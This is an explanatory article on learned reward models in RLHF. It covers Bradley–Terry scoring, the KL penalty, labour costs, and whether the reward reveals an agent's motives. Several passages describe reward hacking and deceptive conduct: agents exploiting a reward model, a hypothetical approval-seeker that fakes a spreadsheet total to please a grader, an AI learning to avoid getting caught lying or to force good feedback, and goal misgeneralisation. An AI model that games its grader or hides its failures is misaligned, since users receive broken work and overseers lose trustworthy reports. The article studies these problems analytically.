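# Learned Reward Models in RLHF: Faster Training and Harder-to-Explain Agent Motivations

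## How a reward model takes the place of human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot specify exactly what they want but can recognise it when they see it, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. It became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and named RLHF as its training method. Developers of leading language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, still use RLHF as one of several training stages.

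A system in training produces far more behaviour than people could read or watch. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, train a second neural network on them, and use that network, called the reward model, to score the rest of the behaviour.

### Agent, reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model is called the agent, and its policy determines which action it takes in each situation. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely.

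*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the subject, illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the current temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, turning the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one earns more reward, so the policy gradually moves towards a sensible rule such as "on below 70, off otherwise". The developer writes only the reward, and the thermostat learns the rule through trial and error.

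The thermostat's reward fits on one line that anyone can check, but many tasks have no such simple formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be computed from its sensor readings, and a rough approximation will often produce a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. It is also hard to write a formula for good writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no right answer to check against, but a reader can still choose between them, which is far easier than writing a good poem.

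For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole reply. The model receives one reward for the reply, and in the standard setup the episode then ends, since the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Unlike the thermostat, which starts by switching at random, the language model already writes fluently before its first reward, because it has learned from a vast body of text and from sample answers.

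### The RLHF loop

The loop has four steps. Its modern form dates from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on video games and simulated robots.

The agent first produces behaviours. In the 2017 work these were stretches of game play or robot movement; for a language model they are two or more replies to the same prompt. Early behaviour can be very bad. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learning to do a backflip starts by moving at random. People can still judge its attempts because they only have to say which of two is closer to a backflip.

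Raters then compare the behaviours in pairs. Christiano and colleagues showed each rater two clips, each one to two seconds long. The rater chose the better clip, called them equally good, or said they could not be compared, in which case the pair was dropped from the data. The researchers preferred comparisons to absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks and the agent learned just as well from them. With text, a rater often ranks several replies at once. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, raters ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave six to thirty-six pairs. Some developers also ask how much better the chosen reply is, but according to Lambert, the common practice is to discard that information and keep only which reply the rater chose.

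Next, developers train the reward model on these preference comparisons. It is usually a copy of a language model that already follows instructions, with a small extra layer that turns its internal activity into a single score for a given prompt and reply. Developers adjust the network until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last step, the agent trains on the reward model's scores. The agent writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make replies with better-than-average scores more likely. This repeats over thousands of batches without human raters.

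Developers differ on how often they collect new comparisons from raters. Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training, using the agent's latest behaviour, and kept updating the reward model as the agent learned. They found that this improved the results and kept the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The InstructGPT recipe instead trained the reward model first, using about 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning with 31,000. Newer recipes often repeat these stages several times. Under all of these schedules, the raters' comparisons affect the agent during reinforcement learning only through the reward model.

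### From comparisons to scores

A rater's choice is not a number, and reinforcement learning needs one. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the gap between two strengths determines how often people prefer one item to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two replies to the same prompt, then

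P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 2. The difference is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of −6 and −7, so a score can't show whether a reply is good unless it is compared with another reply's score. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates one player's chance of beating the other. Because only the differences matter, they rescaled the scores to an average of zero before training the agent.

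To fit the reward model, the training procedure uses the formula to calculate the probability the model gives to the rater's choice in each comparison. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the chosen reply scored 1 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored 1 lower, the probability is only 27% and the penalty is 1.31. The procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the comparisons.

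Real raters don't always follow the formula. They sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in scores. A deeper problem is that people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. As Lambert notes, preferences also shift with context and with how the question is framed, while the reward model has to place every reply to a prompt on a single scale.

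### The KL penalty

The reward model is trained on comparisons of a limited range of replies. If the agent's replies move far outside that range, their scores may keep rising but stop tracking what people like. Training past that point is called over-optimisation. To limit it, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the agent's outputs drift from those of the model it started from. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

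In practice the penalty works reply by reply, in the form that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives in its summary of the standard method:

reward = score − β × (log-probability under the agent − log-probability under the starting model)

Suppose a reply has a score of 2.0 and the agent has become 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so if β is 0.1, the deduction is 0.3 and the agent's reward is 1.7. If both models were equally likely to write the reply, it would keep its full 2.0. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the starting model, which leaves it less room to change in ways that raise its score. To calculate the deduction, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and run it alongside the agent throughout training.

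The reward used to train the agent is therefore a neural network's score minus a penalty. A developer wrote the formula for the penalty, but the formula depends on what a second neural network tends to output.

### Where a reward can come from

A learned reward model is one of several possible sources of reward. A person can give the reward live, as in COACH, a 2017 algorithm that feeds a trainer's positive and negative reactions straight into the agent's learning. A hand-written rule or an automatic check can also produce it, as with the thermostat's two-degree band, the score in a video game, or a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. In RLHF, a model that has learned from human judgements predicts the reward. A language model can also grade each reply against written criteria, which requires no new human comparisons. Direct preference optimisation uses no separate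 reward and trains the agent on the comparisons themselves.

Developers often combine reward models with automatic checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on problems with checkable answers, and in the last stage it combined such problems with reward models for general preferences. According to Lambert, automatic checks have become the main area of innovation, while developers still use RLHF for much of the training on style and on preferences that nobody can turn into a test.

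### Two claims

The trade-off in RLHF joins two separate claims, and one could hold without the other.

A learned reward model makes training faster than having a person score everything. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists among the method's advantages that the user need not give feedback on every interaction between the agent and its surroundings. Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. If a rule already exists, however, a reward model adds work, and for the thermostat it would add nothing else. Someone has to pay for the comparisons, and the developer has to train a second network and run it on every reply.

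The second claim is that a learned reward model makes the agent's motivations harder to interpret. Motivation here means whatever inside the agent explains which actions it chooses across different situations, and does not imply that the agent has feelings. Interpretability is how well a person can work out why a model gives the output it does. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of the learned reward function as a key limitation of current practice and a problem for the safety and interpretability of the resulting model. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, reports that researchers treat most of them as black boxes that give scores without an explanation a person could follow.

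It is easy to accept that a learned reward model makes an agent's motivations harder to explain when the alternative is a thermostat's one-line rule. It is much less obvious when the alternative is a live rater, whose reasons aren't written down either. Leike and colleagues argue that a separate reward model makes an agent easier to understand, because it separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it, so "if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". This depends on whether people can understand the reward model. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) suggests that it could be easier to understand than the agent, because an objective may be simpler than the strategy an agent learns for reaching it. But outsiders have seldom had the chance to try. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning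 and Human Feedback*, observed that developers had historically neither released their reward models openly nor evaluated them rigorously, while people inside and outside the companies heavily scrutinized the finished language models.

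## What "faster" means

"Faster" can mean three things. A method may require fewer hours of human work per training run, reduce the time the agent spends waiting for people's answers during the run, or need fewer training steps (rounds of acting and adjusting) to reach a given level of skill. Improving one of these can make another worse. For example, a person who watches every move can teach an agent in very few steps, but has to be present for all of them.

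A reward model greatly reduces human hours and waiting when the agent needs a lot of practice. An agent sometimes learns in fewer training steps from a reward model than from a hand-written reward, but it can need thousands of times more than with an attentive human teacher.

### People giving reward live

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The agents learned quickly. By their third game of Tetris they cleared about 66 lines on average, while the automatic methods that eventually played far better had learned nothing by game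 100.

The trainer makes this possible by doing work the agent would otherwise have to do. An agent that learns from the game score must figure out which of its earlier moves earned the points. A trainer sees a badly placed piece, understands the trouble it will cause later and presses the key at once. The TAMER agent can therefore pick whichever action it expects the trainer to approve of most, without estimating later rewards.

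*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to an agent that sees only the pixels on the screen. Nine trainers each spent 15 minutes with an agent learning the Atari game Bowling and gave it about 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that bowled better than they did. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues reported that their method needed a few thousand steps of practice, compared with about 10 million for the preference comparisons of Christiano and colleagues. However, they tested only one game, and the agent had a head start because they had already used images from random play to train the part of its network that processes the screen image.

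Live reward does not scale because the trainer has to be present for all the practice, and the practice can't run faster than a person can follow. The Tetris agents placed less than one piece a second. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone had to spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken in the fraction of a second before it. A trainer can also teach only so much. Most Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. An automatic method was clearing about 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games of practice.

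TAMER also learns a reward model. It fits the model to the trainer's key presses and uses it to choose actions, including when the trainer is away. It differs from RLHF mainly in pace. A TAMER agent learns alongside a person in real time, while an RLHF agent practises against the reward model for as long as the developer will pay for computing. The live-feedback algorithm COACH has no reward model, so it is closer to training without a learned reward.

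### Comparisons that run in the background

Christiano and colleagues removed the need for the rater to watch live. The steps of their RLHF loop run at the same time, so the agent can keep training with the latest reward model while the rater decides. The main wait is at the beginning. For the Atari games, the researchers first collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play and trained the reward model on them, because an agent that learned from an untrained reward model might pick up bad behaviour it could not unlearn.

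Comparing clips also makes the rater's job easier. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that it is hard to tell whether a single action by a many-jointed robot is good, but a person can judge the outcome of a whole stretch of movement. The raters in the 2017 work were mostly contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For Atari, they were also asked to play the game for five minutes first. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison.

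The researchers kept the clips to one or two seconds to make the best use of the raters' time. Longer clips made each comparison more informative but gave less information per frame. With very short clips, raters took a while to work out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip at which judging time rose in proportion to length. When they replaced clips with single frames in the robot tasks, performance dropped sharply, and they estimated they would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up for it.

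They also tried to ask only useful questions. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to grade the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained directly on the true reward, although their progress was less stable.

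The seven Atari games were harder. Human raters made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and in separate runs a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. With 3,300 answers from the program, the agent did as well or nearly as well on Pong and BeamRider as one trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Q\*bert it got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of program answers, or slightly worse, and often did about as well as those trained on 40% fewer program answers. With human raters, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers ran each task only once with human raters, so some of the differences between games may be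 due to chance.

The backflip better shows what the method is for, because the simulated robot had no built-in reward for it. The researchers themselves answered about 900 comparisons in under an hour. According to OpenAI, the agent built up about 70 hours of experience in the meantime, in a simulation that ran much faster than real time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

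### The cost of rating everything by hand

We can work out roughly what the reward model saved from the appendix of the 2017 paper. Each Atari run lasted 50 million training steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about 5 hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

Each clip lasted 25 steps, so a full run contains 2 million clips. Comparing them in pairs, using each clip once, would take 1 million comparisons. An agent with no reward model might need a person to score every step, which would take 50 million judgements. The table assumes each judgement takes as long as it did in the experiment.

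| How people supply the reward | Judgements | Hours of work | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every step | 50 million | 50,000 | about $362,500 |
| Compare every clip once, in pairs | 1 million | 1,000 | about $7,250 |
| Compare a sample and train a reward model | 5,000 | 5 | about $36 |

Christiano and colleagues claim that the reward model cuts the human interaction required by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 1,000. This falls between the table's two figures, which are 200 if people would otherwise have compared every clip and 10,000 if they would have scored every step.

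The time saved is just as large. A run took about a day on one rented machine. If a single rater had to compare every clip, the same run would take about 42 days of round-the-clock work, and scoring every step would take almost six years. Extra raters would shorten the wait but would not reduce the wage bill.

The machine cost about $25 for the day, so labour and computing cost roughly the same. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing human feedback further already brought diminishing returns. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved $18 of the $61 total. These are 2017 prices for small networks and untrained raters, and the calculation leaves out the researchers' time.

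### When a learned reward beats the true one

The robot agents trained with 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the program based every answer on the true reward, so the answers contained no extra information.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it gave the agent more guidance on the way to the goal. The reward model learns to give positive scores to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. The agent then receives credit for a promising start before the true reward would have given any, so it can learn from that start sooner. They offered this only as a possible explanation, and the advantage was small.

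The effect is easier to see with human raters. In the driving game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars. Random actions rarely achieve this, so the game's score gives the agent little to learn from. Raters tended to prefer clips in which the car got any closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the human answers worked significantly better than the program's. The task's own reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

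In these cases, the reward model reduced the practice needed to reach a given level by departing from the official reward. The raters' idea of progress happened to match what raised the score.

### Why people have to keep answering

Some of the 5 hours of work has to happen during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start and then trained the agent on the finished reward model, the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

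The reward model had seen only clips of early play. As the agent improved, it reached situations those clips did not cover. The reward model had captured only part of what the true reward measured, and the agent over-optimised for that part. Raters therefore have to keep comparing clips, though less often over time. In the Atari runs, the rate of comparisons fell to about half after 5 million frames and to about a tenth after 45 million.

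Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) tried to reduce this continuing work in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worried that people who answer thousands of comparisons get tired and make more mistakes. Their system trains another model on the first answers and uses it to answer some of the remaining comparisons. This cut human input by up to 30% without a large loss of performance on simulated robots. But they used a program to simulate the raters, so the experiment can't show whether shorter sessions would make real people more accurate. Their method also trains the reward model, which is itself an estimate of the raters' preferences, partly on another model's estimates of their answers.

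### The accounts for language models

Language models changed the balance between labour and computing. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that teaching a model to summarise text took 60,000 human labels, more than ten times as many as an Atari game. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, used about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. Reinforcement learning for its 6.7-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, compared with one day for an Atari run.

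In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. Some of that advantage came from length, since the raters tended to like longer summaries and the models learned to write them.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, choosing them with a screening test. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so reinforcement learning added less than 2% to the computing used.

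InstructGPT also shows that the thousandfold saving in Atari doesn't carry over. The raters had ranked replies to slightly more prompts (about 33,000) than the agent later trained on (about 31,000). The agent writes new replies to the same prompts as it changes, so the reward model still saved raters some work, but far less than a factor of 1,000. Much of the benefit came from finishing the ratings before the run began, so training never had to wait for them. Developers could also reuse the reward model in runs with different settings without collecting more labels.

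Collecting all the human feedback in advance brings back the problem from Pong, and some developers kept collecting it during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes gathering part of the data from models already trained with RLHF, and updating the data and the models roughly every week.

More recent work also uses fresh comparisons to save labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed set of comparisons uses expensive feedback inefficiently, because the range of possible texts is enormous and the developer can't direct questions to the parts where answers would help most. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a system at Google DeepMind that updates both the reward model and the agent as answers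 arrive. The reward model also estimates the uncertainty of each score, and the system uses those estimates to choose the comparisons that should improve the reward model most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues expect the gain to grow to a factor of 1,000, with 1 million labels matching the results of 1 billion. That prediction extrapolates to 50 times as many labels as they needed for the tenfold result, so the tenfold gain is much better supported. The method needs fewer answers than the InstructGPT recipe, but it is less convenient because it needs them during the run, when a slow rater can delay learning.

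### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two replies the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an accurate reward model can still make training very slow.

The algorithm favours replies that score above the average, so it barely changes the agent when all the replies the agent is likely to write get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a reply's score and the agent's average score on that prompt.

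Suppose an agent is equally likely to write three replies. One reward model scores them −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Both put the replies in the same order, so they are equally accurate. But the variance of the scores is about 0.67 for the first model and 0.0067 for the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would remove this difference, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. After that, a low variance means that the replies the agent is likely to write score almost alike, and the large differences in score are among replies it hardly ever writes.

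They proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks:

minimum time ∝ 1 / (variance)^(1/3)

An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this limit, no matter how accurate the reward model is. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the agent arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one improves it quickly.

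To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. Asking people to judge every result would have cost too much, so a separate, high-quality reward model served as the "true" reward. They made a copy of the true reward that kept its ranking of replies but moved the scores closer together. This copy was 100% accurate and had a variance of 0.11. The agent improved significantly more slowly with it than with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the agent's own reply pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

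During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on some of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. Similarly, the robots learned slightly better from 1,400 comparisons than from the true reward. In both cases, the learned reward gave the agent clearer differences to learn from. The lead was temporary, and with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Accuracy therefore still matters, and accuracy and variance together best predicted early progress on the true reward.

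The reward model's variance was 0.31 when none of its training comparisons came from the agent's own replies, and 0.63 when all of them did. Collecting new comparisons of the agent's own replies can therefore speed up training as well as correct the reward model's mistakes. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one language model was not always the best for another, because the two write different replies and a reward model's scores can separate one set better than the other. A developer who reuses an old reward model on a new agent avoids collecting new labels, but may need more training steps to get the same improvement.

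## What the reward signal tells us about an agent's motivations

After training, a developer can look up the score each reply earned. Those scores may not explain why the agent acts as it does, because agents with different motivations can earn the same scores.

### Three assistants with identical rewards

Imagine that a company trains three assistants on the same prompts with the same reward model. During training they write the same replies and earn the same reward, but for different reasons. The *helper* cares about the user's problem. The *approval-seeker* cares about the grader (whatever scores its replies) and writes what it expects the grader to like. The *habit-follower* has no overall aim, only learned habits, such as extending a formula's range when a total looks wrong and ending with a friendly offer of more help.

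A user asks for help with a spreadsheet that shows the wrong total for March. The program has stored some of the amounts as text and left them out of the sum, a fault that never came up in training. An agent that wants to help the user finds the cause and converts the text to numbers, so April's total will be right too. An agent that wants the grader's approval does the same if it expects the grader to check the formulas. If it expects the grader to look only at the total, it may just type the correct figure into the cell. An agent that follows habits from training extends the formula's range, which usually worked in training but doesn't correct this total, and offers more help.

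The three agents would also behave differently if no grader were present. The helper would carry on as before, and so would the habit-follower as long as the requests looked familiar. The approval-seeker would have nothing to aim for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that nothing then ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers intended.

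If a user's need changed but the grader's likely verdict stayed the same, an agent that cares about the user's problem would change its reply, while one that seeks the grader's approval would not. An agent's motivation is whatever inside it explains such differences. Saying that the first agent "cares" about the user's problem means only that its choices depend on that problem.

An agent's motivation therefore differs from its behaviour in the situations people have observed, and from the developer's intention, which was the same for all three assistants. It also differs from the reward signal, a number computed outside the agent during training. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a goal as a state the agent steers towards from a goal as a measure of success. The reward is a measure of success. Once training ends, the agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from the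 reward, so whatever it steers towards must already be inside it.

Real agents may be a mix of types. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training.

### The argument for reading motives from the reward

The best case for reward models as an aid to interpretability is the argument from Leike and colleagues that understanding the reward function tells us what the agent is optimising for. It rests on three premises:

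1. Developers learn the reward function separately from the agent's policy.
2. People can understand the reward function.
3. Reinforcement learning produces an agent that optimises that reward function.

The first premise is true of RLHF by design and is useful in practice. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 comparison of learned rewards with the real scores in nine Atari games. The two matched well in BeamRider, Hero and Q\*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. If an agent plays Breakout badly, a developer doesn't need to work out its strategy to see that the reward model is at least partly responsible. In another experiment from the same work, researchers froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the game score fell sharply, which showed that the agent was exploiting the reward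 model.

For the second premise, Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They argue that the reward model should therefore be easier to interpret and debug than the policy. This doesn't quite follow, because a reader can choose between two poems about a goldfish in seconds and still struggle to explain the choice. A network that has learned to imitate such choices may be just as hard to explain.

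The argument applies even to a poor reward model. Leike and colleagues also assume that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, but they need that assumption for the agent to behave well, not for it to be interpretable. If people could see that a reward model gave flattery high scores, they would know that the agent was optimising for flattery. People could therefore know an agent's motives even when training has gone wrong, if the argument is right. That would be an advantage over a live rater, whose standards nobody can copy and test on a million examples.

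The argument depends mostly on the third premise, where "optimises" could mean either that the agent's behaviour earns a high reward or that the agent aims at the reward. The first is true of all three assistants, but the second is true only of the approval-seeker.

### What the reward predicts about behaviour

In training with a KL penalty, mathematics gives an exact answer to what a perfectly trained agent would do. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, state the formula, which earlier researchers derived:

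final probability of a reply = starting probability × e^(score / β) / Z

The starting probability is how likely the original model was to write the reply, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Z makes the probabilities of all possible replies to the prompt add up to 1.

Suppose an agent can give only two replies to a prompt, and before training it writes reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time. The reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.3, and β is 0.1. The difference in score divided by β is 3, so training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^3, or about 20. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, and the agent now writes B about 83% of the time.

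At that point both replies earn the same reward after the penalty, about 1.16. The penalty lowers B's score by 0.14 because the agent has become more likely to write B, and raises A's by 0.16 because the agent has become less likely to write A. Training stops there because moving further towards B would increase the penalty by more than the score.

The formula also shows that behaviour depends on β and the starting model as well as the reward. With a β of 1, the same scores would raise the chance of B only from 20% to 25%. If β stayed at 0.1 but the model started with a 1% chance of writing B, it would end with a chance of about 17%. Someone who understood the reward model perfectly would still need to know both to predict how often the agent writes B.

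With all three, we could predict how a perfectly trained agent would respond to its training prompts. Real training is imperfect, and it only adjusts the agent on the prompts developers use, so an agent might follow the formula closely on those prompts and depart from it on others.

Even if an agent's replies matched the formula perfectly, we couldn't tell its motive from them, because the formula gives only the probability of each reply, not how the agent arrives at it. An agent that writes reply B 83% of the time might do so to help, to win approval, or out of habit.

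Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to show how one score can combine several qualities without distinguishing them. If the qualities are statistically independent, the score is a sum of separate terms, such as one for accuracy and one for a cheerful tone. Some of these qualities may correlate with raters' preferences even though nobody meant to reward them. If accurate replies in training also happened to be cheerful, an agent could earn its reward by aiming at accuracy, cheerfulness or both. Someone who could read the reward model would see how much each quality added to the score, but not which one the agent had learned to aim at.

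### From human intention to reward model

An agent's motives can differ from what people wanted because the reward model doesn't capture what they intended, or because the agent learns to pursue something other than what the reward model rewards.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model can capture most of an objective and still lead the agent to a bad solution. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how reward might shape the motives of future AI, gives the example of a penalty for lying, which looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Raters can reject only the lies they notice, so a reward model trained on their judgments may penalise only noticeable lies. Byrnes expects an AI trained on such rewards to end up avoiding getting caught. Similarly, raters who check only the total in a spreadsheet will train the reward model to reward based only on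 the total.

This gap is a serious problem for alignment, but it does not undermine Leike and colleagues' argument about interpretability. A person who fully understood the reward model would see that its scores did not depend on the formulas, and could then predict that training would not discourage an assistant from typing in the answer.

They would still need a clear idea of what people intended in order to spot the difference. When Vika (2018) announced the paper in *New safety research agenda*, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people's judgement may be sound only in a narrow range of familiar situations. He argued that outside that range, it is hard even to define what it would mean for an agent to be aligned with its user. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's scope.

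### From reward model to agent

Leike and colleagues also recognised the second gap, which they called the "reward-result gap". It is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent appears to optimise, judging by its behaviour. They mostly explain it by shortcomings in training, such as rewards that are too rare to learn from or too little exploration by the agent.

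Behaviour alone can't show how large this gap is. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, but Leike and colleagues note that more than one reward can fit. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no other action could have earned more.

An agent's motivations can also differ from what its reward suggests when training succeeds. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent earns high reward in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, which had led it to the coin in training. The reward was clear, but anyone who used it to infer the agent's motive would have been wrong.

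In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents in mazes to reach one object each, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for every other step. An agent trained to reach a red cross could earn the same reward by looking for crosses, for red things, or only for red crosses.

To find out what each agent had learned, Brown and Young put it in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair. They gave each object a score for each agent, using the same kind of formula that turns raters' comparisons into a reward model's scores. For about 90% of the held-back pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences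 in situations that training had not covered.

The reward did not reveal what the agents preferred. They tended to value shape more than colour, although the reward did not favour either. Most of the agents had trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million. Afterwards, they still valued features of the first object, even when the second shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the training order could change the final preferences significantly.

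These were small networks that took pictures of mazes as input, so the details may not apply to language models. But language models also train in several stages, and the reward from the last stage may be a poor guide to what the model learned in earlier stages.

### Whether agents aim at reward

Turner (2022) rejects the third premise in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that trained agents will not generally aim at reward. Suppose a person rewards an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the reward, which here means recognising rubbish, picking it up and taking it to the bin. Turner describes this process as "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If the agent later discovers that the reward comes from a button, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any tendency to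 act for the sake of reward.

Turner argues that developers who keep the agents that earn the most reward will not necessarily end up with agents that want reward, because this selection favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that want reward, agents that want the goal and agents that want red things. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet did not produce creatures whose overriding aim is to pass on their genes.

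On Turner's account, the approval-seeker is the least likely of the three assistants. We could use a reward model to learn what training had strengthened, but it would not contain the agent's goal. Turner limited his argument to a class of algorithms that includes PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

Critics replied that the argument fails for agents that use a reward function to plan. Leike and colleagues discuss agents that search through possible plans and could score each one with the reward model before acting. Such an agent does aim for a high score from the reward model, so the third premise is close to literally true of it. But standard RLHF uses the reward model only to train the assistant, which then runs without it.

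Unlike Turner, Byrnes expects training to fit the motives of future AI systems too closely to the reward, so that the systems exploit every mistake in it. For instance, if human feedback is part of the reward, an AI might force people to give good feedback. Stopping training earlier could loosen the fit, but Byrnes thinks this would cause other problems, such as motives that depend on the order in which the agent learned things. His argument is mainly about a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn much as the brain does.

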